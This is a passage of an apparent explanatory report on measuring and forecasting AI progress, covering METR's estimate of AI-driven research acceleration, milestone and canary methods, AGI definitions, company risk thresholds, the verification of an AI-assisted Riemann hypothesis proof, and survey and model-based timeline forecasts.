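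The choice of starting date can also change the ratio. In the spring of 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared estimates using several starting dates. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3, because the later trend line covered only a couple of months and one large jump. Anthropic's later system cards did not support a sustained doubling. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is more robust than the spring estimates because it uses more models, but its interval still includes both lower figures.

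Faster progress may have causes other than AI's help with research. The 2024 speed-up on Epoch AI's index roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and AI contributed little to the research behind it. A new training method could similarly have caused the speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. It is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because a company can spend more on many things other than training runs.

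METR's estimate applies to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned that progress on messy tasks may not have sped up as much. METR also said it might have understated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

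### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even a reliable 1.7 would not establish that progress will keep accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a July 2026 note for METR called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss a paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. A simplified model makes the crux clear. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, $R$ the research effort that goes into it, and $g$ its growth rate:

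$$g = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research and research effort $R$ grows in proportion to software quality $A$, then the growth rate $g$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, every doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 15%, so progress accelerates. With the values swapped, every doubling lowers it by 13%, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. While people still do part of the research, effort grows more slowly than $A$, so acceleration requires a larger $\lambda$ relative to $\beta$.

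A single measured speed-up is not enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers who adopt a good tool get faster once, which raises $g$ whether or not the gain will build on itself. Whether it does depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than improvements get harder to find. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data came in.

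### What outsiders can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

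Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk showing other companies how to go faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. The second reason is partly persuasive, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger METR was investigating. But it doesn't obviously justify withholding how METR arrived at 80%, and neither reason rules out letting a second independent group examine the same data in confidence.

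METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Evidence of fast progress may appeal to investors but may also prompt regulators to intervene, so it's hard to tell which result the company would have preferred.

Readers can redo the attribution arithmetic with their own assumptions and compare the claims with public scores. They can't recompute AECI, whose benchmarks are mostly private, or examine the compute records. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, outsiders could make a better check by running them on public benchmarks to see whether they lie above the old trend. The released versions may differ from the ones METR saw, however, and outsiders won't be able to test any model that Anthropic keeps for its own use. In the interviews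 by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to its models' abilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

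## Choosing milestones and recognising when they are reached

Most milestones turn a gradual change into an event with a date, which loses information. If a company sets its threshold at 50% success, a rise from 48% to 50% reaches the milestone, but the much larger rise from 2% to 48% does not. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has either been crossed or not, but METR could only place the underlying quantity between 1.3 and 3.

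People accept the loss because a law has to specify when a duty starts, and a forecaster needs an event that either happens or doesn't. A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index provides neither a start date nor such an event.

### What makes a milestone useful

Someone other than the claimant should be able to check whether a milestone has been reached, using a rule set before the attempt. Some proposed milestones can't be checked this way. For example, a 2021 list of milestones towards human-level AI includes "conscious perception", the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective, but no test result would settle whether a machine has it.

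A milestone should also have no easy shortcut. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes two announcements from late 2025 that show how easily one can be missed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved ten of Paul Erdős's problems, but the model had reproduced overlooked solutions it found on the internet. Ten days later the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 in six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, pointed out that the problem exists in two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem, and without that condition it follows from a known theorem. The checker correctly confirmed that the proof established the statement, but people have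 to decide whether a statement is the one they cared about.

A milestone's relevance also depends on who is asking. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares AI-generated proofs to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but have nothing to do with mountaineering. Someone who wants to know how well mathematicians understand prime numbers should agree with her, but for someone measuring AI, the technological achievement is what matters.

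Reaching a milestone is better evidence of general ability if the milestone was chosen beforehand. Suppose that mathematics has 1,000 old unsolved problems and that 50 of them are easy for a machine, but nobody knows which. AI systems will solve those 50 first, and each solution will look like a breakthrough because people had failed at the problem for decades. If someone instead picks one problem in advance, there is only a 5% chance that it is one of the 50, so a solution to it is much better evidence of general mathematical ability.

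### Canaries

A forecast of one distant event is little help to people who must act before it happens. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) therefore look for earlier milestones that many later ones depend on. The first version of this work, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), won the best-paper award at EPAI. Once someone has chosen the event they want warning of, the method has three steps.

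The organisers first ask experts about the limitations of current AI. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, but they know the limits of the methods they use every day. Psychologists can name human abilities that they find missing in machines. The organisers then make overcoming each limitation a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend interviewing experts first, then surveying a larger group to see which milestones others accept.

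Next the experts draw a directed graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. They can draw graphs separately and merge them in a discussion, or build one together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, they look for canaries, which are either nodes with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks, which lie on the only path to something important. The graph below takes five abilities and four arrows from Cremer and Whittlestone's map. The arrows into human-level AI are added here to complete the example.

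| Milestone | Arrows lead to | Outgoing arrows | All later milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract representation | Flexible memory | 1 | 5 |
| Flexible memory | Reinterpretation, continual learning, brittle environments | 3 | 4 |
| Reinterpreting old data | Human-level AI | 1 | 1 |
| Continual learning | Human-level AI | 1 | 1 |
| Coping with brittle environments | Human-level AI | 1 | 1 |
| Human-level AI | none | 0 | 0 |

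Flexible memory has the most arrows in the graph, which makes it a canary, or early warning sign. An agent that learns over time must store, retrieve and modify what it learned before, and one that waits a long time for a reward must remember which of its actions led to it. Abstract representation has only one arrow, but it is a bottleneck for everything else in the graph. It would be reached first and would give the longest but vaguest warning.

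Suppose someone finds a way for machines to cope with brittle environments using abstract representation alone, and adds an arrow from abstract representation to that ability. If human-level AI needs all three of the abilities that lead to it, flexible memory is still a bottleneck, because the other two still depend on it. If any one of the three is enough, human-level AI could now be reached without flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone let each study decide whether an arrow means "helps" or "is necessary". This makes the method adaptable, but two groups with identical diagrams could name different canaries.

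Even a strictly necessary milestone may give weak warning. If event $H$ can't happen without milestone $M$, then over any fixed period

$$P(H \mid M) = \frac{P(H)}{P(M)}$$

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and cannot happen without a milestone that has a 50% chance. Reaching the milestone raises the event's chance to 20%. If the milestone already had a 90% chance, reaching it raises the event's chance only to 11%. The most informative canaries are therefore those that few people expected so soon, which a method that selects milestones by counting arrows ignores.

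### Have the canaries been met?

Cremer and Whittlestone give two illustrations, neither of which is a finding by a panel of experts. In the one on voter manipulation, they describe whom they would interview, such as managers of online campaigns and people who run fake accounts for governments. They then assume the interviews would identify language ability as the main obstacle, because people stop talking to an account once they notice it is a bot. Their example of a canary that might follow is sentiment analysis, the recognition of attitudes in text.

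High-level machine intelligence here means AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. To map the milestones towards it, Cremer and Whittlestone drew on interviews in which Cremer had asked 25 experts what was holding machine learning back, which produced 34 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows between milestones and picked the canaries, the milestones meant to give early warning, without the experts, and they describe the map as far from definitive.

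Chatbots have held fluent conversations since GPT-3.5, so the language barrier in the voter example has fallen. This doesn't show that elections are easier to manipulate. Cremer and Whittlestone noted that the effect of earlier attempts to manipulate voters was contested, and better conversation removes only the obstacle they assumed was the main one.

The other illustration has three canaries. *Positing unobservables* is the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. GPT-6 Astra can work out the hidden rules and goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so this canary seems to have been reached, at least in small artificial worlds.

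*Flexible memory* is harder to judge. Astra needed the harness's help with memory to do its best on those games, so some of the memory was in the software around the model. That may still count, because the paper's definition of high-level machine intelligence allows a collection of systems. But the harness helped only within a single game, and Cremer and Whittlestone meant knowledge that a system can carry into new tasks and keep updating.

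The remaining canary, *representations that allow variable binding*, is a system's ability to attach symbols to what it has learned and reuse them. An arrow on the map links it to mathematical reasoning, which AI systems now plainly have. If the arrow marks a necessary condition, either systems met this canary some time ago, or they reached advanced mathematics by another route and the arrow was wrong. Test scores can't show which happened.

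The three milestones have largely been reached, but nobody can say when. None was defined by a test and a pass mark, which a monitoring body would need before it could raise an alarm. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted others to try the method and compare its predictions with events. They also saw a danger that a good map of which advances make others possible would help people who want to make those advances faster.

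Their EPAI colleagues John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas looked for a single milestone in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020). They argue that researchers may at some point understand the problem of AGI well enough to have a clear plan for building it, and that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could then greatly shorten the time left. Before that point, spending billions more would speed up progress much less. They worry that governments may abruptly lose interest in openness and cooperation once they believe the point has passed. Governments could react this way even if they were mistaken, so a false alarm would be harmful. Cremer and Whittlestone prefer false alarms to missed warnings, which makes sense for a canary that prompts a public debate but less sense for one that might start a race.

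### Definitions of general intelligence

AGI is the most discussed milestone in the field, and the written definitions differ mainly in how much they leave to judgement.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines several levels of performance instead of a single threshold. A system is "Competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. A general system must reach the level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging", one step below Competent. The levels are a sensible vocabulary, but the paper doesn't fix the list of tasks, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about a system's level.

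Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are far more specific. AGI for them matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow a standard psychological theory of human abilities, divide cognition into ten domains such as reading and writing, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and give each one a tenth of the total:

$$\text{AGI score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.1\, s_i$$

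Here $s_i$ is the share of domain $i$ that a system has mastered. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. A system with nine perfect domains and no ability to store new memories would score 90%, though it would be a very poor colleague because it would remember nothing from previous days. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, so this system would not qualify, but in intermediate scores, strength in some domains can still mask a severe weakness in another.

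Forecasting sites need rules that a stranger can apply, and Metaculus has written some for "weakly general AI". One unified system must:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest, used for its silver medal;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which the system works out what a pronoun refers to;
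- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

These rules are checkable, but they have aged badly. The limit on past exams was a reasonable guard against contamination, but a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten, and an outsider can't count them. A system could therefore far exceed the ability the question was meant to capture without ever meeting its terms. Precise rules can fail to recognise a milestone that has been reached as easily as vague rules can recognise one too early.

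The claim that Astra is AGI depends on these choices. Astra nearly completed ARC Prize's games in one of the two official harnesses, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. That seems right even on the better of the two scores, because the games share one format, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire. OpenAI's agents were also still failing most of the company's own longer research tasks in October, and it would be odd to call a system generally human-level while its makers are recording such failures.

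### Thresholds with consequences

AI companies have written milestones that require them to act once a model reaches a given level of ability. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber ability is "Critical" if the model can use tools, without human help, to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model at "High", the level below, needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

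OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it classed Astra as its first model at that level.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. By contrast, a year earlier it had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the risk from known weapons required them, although it had not concluded that it did.

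"We can't rule it out" and "we judge that it hasn't happened" put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Which one is appropriate depends on the cost of each mistake. If safeguards cost $C$ and leaving them off a model that has crossed the line would cost $L$, they are worth having when the probability $p$ of a crossing satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a loss would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, a 5% chance of that loss is enough to justify them. For new biological weapons the ratio is presumably far larger than 20, so a verdict of "not crossed" would be hard to justify without strong evidence. But if a company treated every threshold as crossed at the first doubt, the thresholds would no longer be useful for distinguishing between models, and staff would come to see them as a formality.

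The company that bears the cost of the safeguards also judges whether a milestone has been reached. Few people with inside access have publicly given their own verdict, but Ajeya Cotra has said she thinks Anthropic has already passed its line for "dramatic acceleration".

### From the olympiad to the Riemann Hypothesis

Milestones should be easiest to recognise in mathematics, where the International Mathematical Olympiad was for a while the standard one. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. Neither system met the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge, proposed by researchers some years earlier, which required open-source software and proofs in Lean. By then few people cared about those terms, because AI systems could clearly solve olympiad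 problems at gold-medal level.

The Riemann Hypothesis is of a different order. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There is a smooth formula, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, for roughly how many primes there are up to $x$. How far the true count $\pi(x)$ can stray from it depends on a number $\theta$, which is set by the points where Riemann's zeta function equals zero. Leaving out slowly growing factors,

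$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \lesssim x^{\theta}$$

Mathematicians know that $\theta$ lies between 1/2 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that it equals 1/2, the best possible value. For numbers up to $10^{20}$, $\theta = 0.75$ would allow an error of around $10^{15}$, while $\theta = 1/2$ would allow only about $10^{10}$. A weaker claim, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is that $\theta$ is less than 1. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is therefore a milestone at the end of a continuous scale, and proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is an intermediate one.

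OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says he never expected to see even the October result in his lifetime, and calls the November one "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Anyone who had chosen a quasi-Riemann proof as a canary, or early-warning milestone, would have had 45 days' warning of the full proof. Anthropic had little more, having written in August that it did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Cremer and Whittlestone had warned that one advance might follow another too quickly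 for anyone to prepare.

### What the checkers checked

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Within a day or so, James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof was correct at 98% to 99%, but he cautioned that someone still had to check that the code proved the intended hypothesis (*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026)). With Erdős problem 124, the code had proved a different statement from the intended one.

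Mathematicians had written the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, before it was proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported this formal statement in July 2025. Volunteers used two separate comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This rules out the possibility that the proof was of an easier statement.

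Another shortcut would be to slip in an unproved assumption, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A proof could also exploit a bug in the checker. Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel approves each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement by the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, which lists several independent checkers, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy of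 the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. On 21 November the organisations certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

That is stronger evidence than most published theorems get. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that nobody had documented a serious error by 1 December.

It is less clear how well people understand the proof. Alpöge said that the written argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many newspapers repeated, but later admitted that this was a joke. He also conceded that the code was "full of garbage" (Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*). On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published versions of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter one and is writing an account for human readers. His draft of 22 November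 ran to 265 pages, and several intermediate results still lacked proofs that people could readily follow (Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026)). Longer expositions exist, but AI wrote much of them and no independent person has reviewed them in full.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", wrote that the journey to rigorous human understanding would be arduous, and announced no award. Its rules require publication, at least two further years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so they rule out a prize before December 2028. The institute's president has said that it wrote the rules before AI and is still discussing what to do.

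"AI has proved the Riemann Hypothesis" is therefore true in the sense that matters most for measuring AI, though AI may not deserve all the credit. Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him. Outsiders can't tell how far Claude would have got without him, and Anthropic had not released the version he used. Credit is even more disputed for the Navier–Stokes equations, the fluid-flow problem that OpenAI claimed in September to have settled. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI stated its results fully in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, said that OpenAI had followed the same route as they had. Others accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which it denies.

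### How much the proof proves about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign for dangerous AI. In comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he adds that only a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035, and that the methods should generalise to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI.

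He is right that naming the problem beforehand removes the suspicion that AI had solved only easy ones. The surprise also makes the proof a much stronger canary. But it is a canary in a looser sense than Cremer and Whittlestone's, because nothing dangerous depends on the distribution of primes. The proof makes little else possible by itself and is a sign of how capable the system behind it is. The proof's weight as evidence depends on how much more likely such a proof is if dangerous AI is close than if it isn't.

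A Lean proof is an unrepresentative example of AI research because it is about as easy to test as any product. A program can reject a wrong step in moments, millions of times over, without human review. Some AI research can be tested in a similar way, such as making a training run cheaper. Deciding which experiment is worth running is harder to test, and METR found that AI models were still weak at it in the month of the Riemann proof.

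## Forecasting when capabilities will arrive

The Riemann proof came about 28 years earlier than AI researchers had expected. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a group that surveys the field, asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, two months before the proof.

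Forecasters mainly estimate when AI capabilities will arrive by surveying researchers, running panels and tournaments, extrapolating trends, or building explicit models of how progress happens.

### Surveys of researchers

A survey turns opinions about when a capability will arrive into a curve of probability against time. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Cremer and Whittlestone use the same phrase for something much less demanding.) AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Half gave the number of years until they expected the chance of such machines existing to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.

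Analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's survey answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). AI Impacts used gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for waiting times, and averaged 1,714 of them. The average curve reached 50% probability in 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

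How forecasts are averaged matters when people disagree a lot. Suppose three researchers think a capability has a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 20 and 100 years respectively, and each one's curve has the simplest gamma form, $F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$, where $m$ is that researcher's median. The average curve reaches 50% after about 18 years, but the average of the three medians is 42 years. The average curve also reaches 10% in under two years, and three-quarters of that 10% comes from the researcher with the 5-year median.

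The wording of the question matters even more. The 2023 respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and that curve reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the curve for every *task*. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the gap comes from the wording rather than from anything the researchers knew about AI.

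*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also describes a "moving horizon" in surveys, a tendency to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks, though the evidence comes from a small dataset. The 2047 estimate was 24 years away and fits this pattern, but the 2022 survey's estimate of 2060 was 38 years away and doesn't. Results can also be distorted by who agrees to take part. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to their interviews on automated AI research, and only 25 agreed.

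### Panels and tournaments

Researchers can survey the same panel repeatedly to see how its members change their minds and to score their forecasts later. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

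FRI asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, defining AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median estimate was an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%, so 2050 is not the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%, which would be some years after 2050.

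FRI once misreported this kind of question. It asked experts what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which FRI presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But one expert might be certain that 23% of colleagues will say "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everybody will and otherwise expects nobody to. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks the panel might agree on rapid progress. FRI corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after a critic writing as titotal pointed out the error.

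Metaculus collects forecasts from the public and publishes the median. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Both forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, and the criteria for "weakly general AI" are now outdated.

AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. When FRI tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. This matters because most forecasts about AI are conditional on something, such as governments not intervening.

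### Extending a trend

Extrapolation needs a dated series of measurements, a target level and an assumption about the pace. If a model has a time horizon of $H_0$ and the horizon doubles every $D$ months, it reaches the target $H^*$ after

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

If a time horizon of 16 hours doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach one working month (167 hours) in 12 months and one working year (2,000 hours) in 25 months. At the average pace since 2019, about 6.4 months per doubling, reaching one working year would take 45 months. The data can constrain the pace, but the forecaster has to decide how long a task an AI must manage before it can, say, replace a programmer.

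AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used this method to predict when the "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters also considered that doublings might get shorter. If each one takes 10% less time than the last, the year-long horizon in the example arrives after 19 months instead of 25. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into $3.6/0.1 = 36$ months. No real quantity can grow like that for long, so a forecaster who uses such a curve also has to decide at what point it no longer applies.

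Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two mistakes he made when extrapolating trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also measured benchmark progress in percentage points. On a scale like Epoch AI's, a rise from 2% to 4% counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can start rising quickly without any change in the underlying trend.

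### Explicit models

A model can include effects that a straight-line extrapolation leaves out, such as AI speeding up AI research. The forecaster chooses a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A computer draws a value from each range, simulates the following years, and repeats this many times. The forecast probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of simulations that reach it by then.

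The AI Futures Project's current model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), forecasts milestones such as the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power this takes. Its median date for full automation of coding is 3 to 5 years later than in the group's April 2025 model, mainly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research, with little new evidence.

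Forecast dates have since moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. After METR reported on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

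METR's result was unlikely under their model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. To update the model, the forecasters kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 times speed-up. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later.

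Filtering in this way treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR itself was very unsure of it. Suppose instead that METR would be $L$ times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up really was that large than if it was smaller. Starting from 4%, the updated probability is

$$\frac{0.04L}{0.04L + 0.96}$$

With $L = 5$ that is 17%, and with $L = 20$ it is 45%. So a noisy report should not override a confident prior belief. But an outcome that a model rated under 4% is a reason to doubt that model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions.

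Several simpler calculations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these rely on Anthropic's progress, its staff's reports of their own productivity, or its records of how much research AI leads, so an error in Anthropic's data could move several of the dates together.

### What each date refers to

| Source | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |
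| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem | | Median about 2054 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | | Median October 2032 |
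| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI automates all white-collar work | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Much of the spread in this table comes from differences in the events being forecast. Metaculus collected its two medians at the same time, yet they are four years apart. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at one profession, while FRI's AGI must excel in all non-physical ones. Requiring most panelists to agree also adds a delay, since people can argue for years about whether an existing system qualifies.

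New evidence has usually moved forecasts less than changes in definition have. METR's report moved Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, with the definition unchanged. That is a big revision, but far smaller than the 69-year gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation".

Definitions don't fully explain the differences between these forecasts. AI that automates all white-collar work is at least roughly as demanding a milestone as FRI's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it about an even chance before 2028, while the median forecast of FRI's experts is 2050. The no-slowdown condition and the November evidence account for part of that gap. The rest is real disagreement, probably in large part about whether AI that does AI research will make progress much faster. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz takes a position in between,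 putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under".

### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

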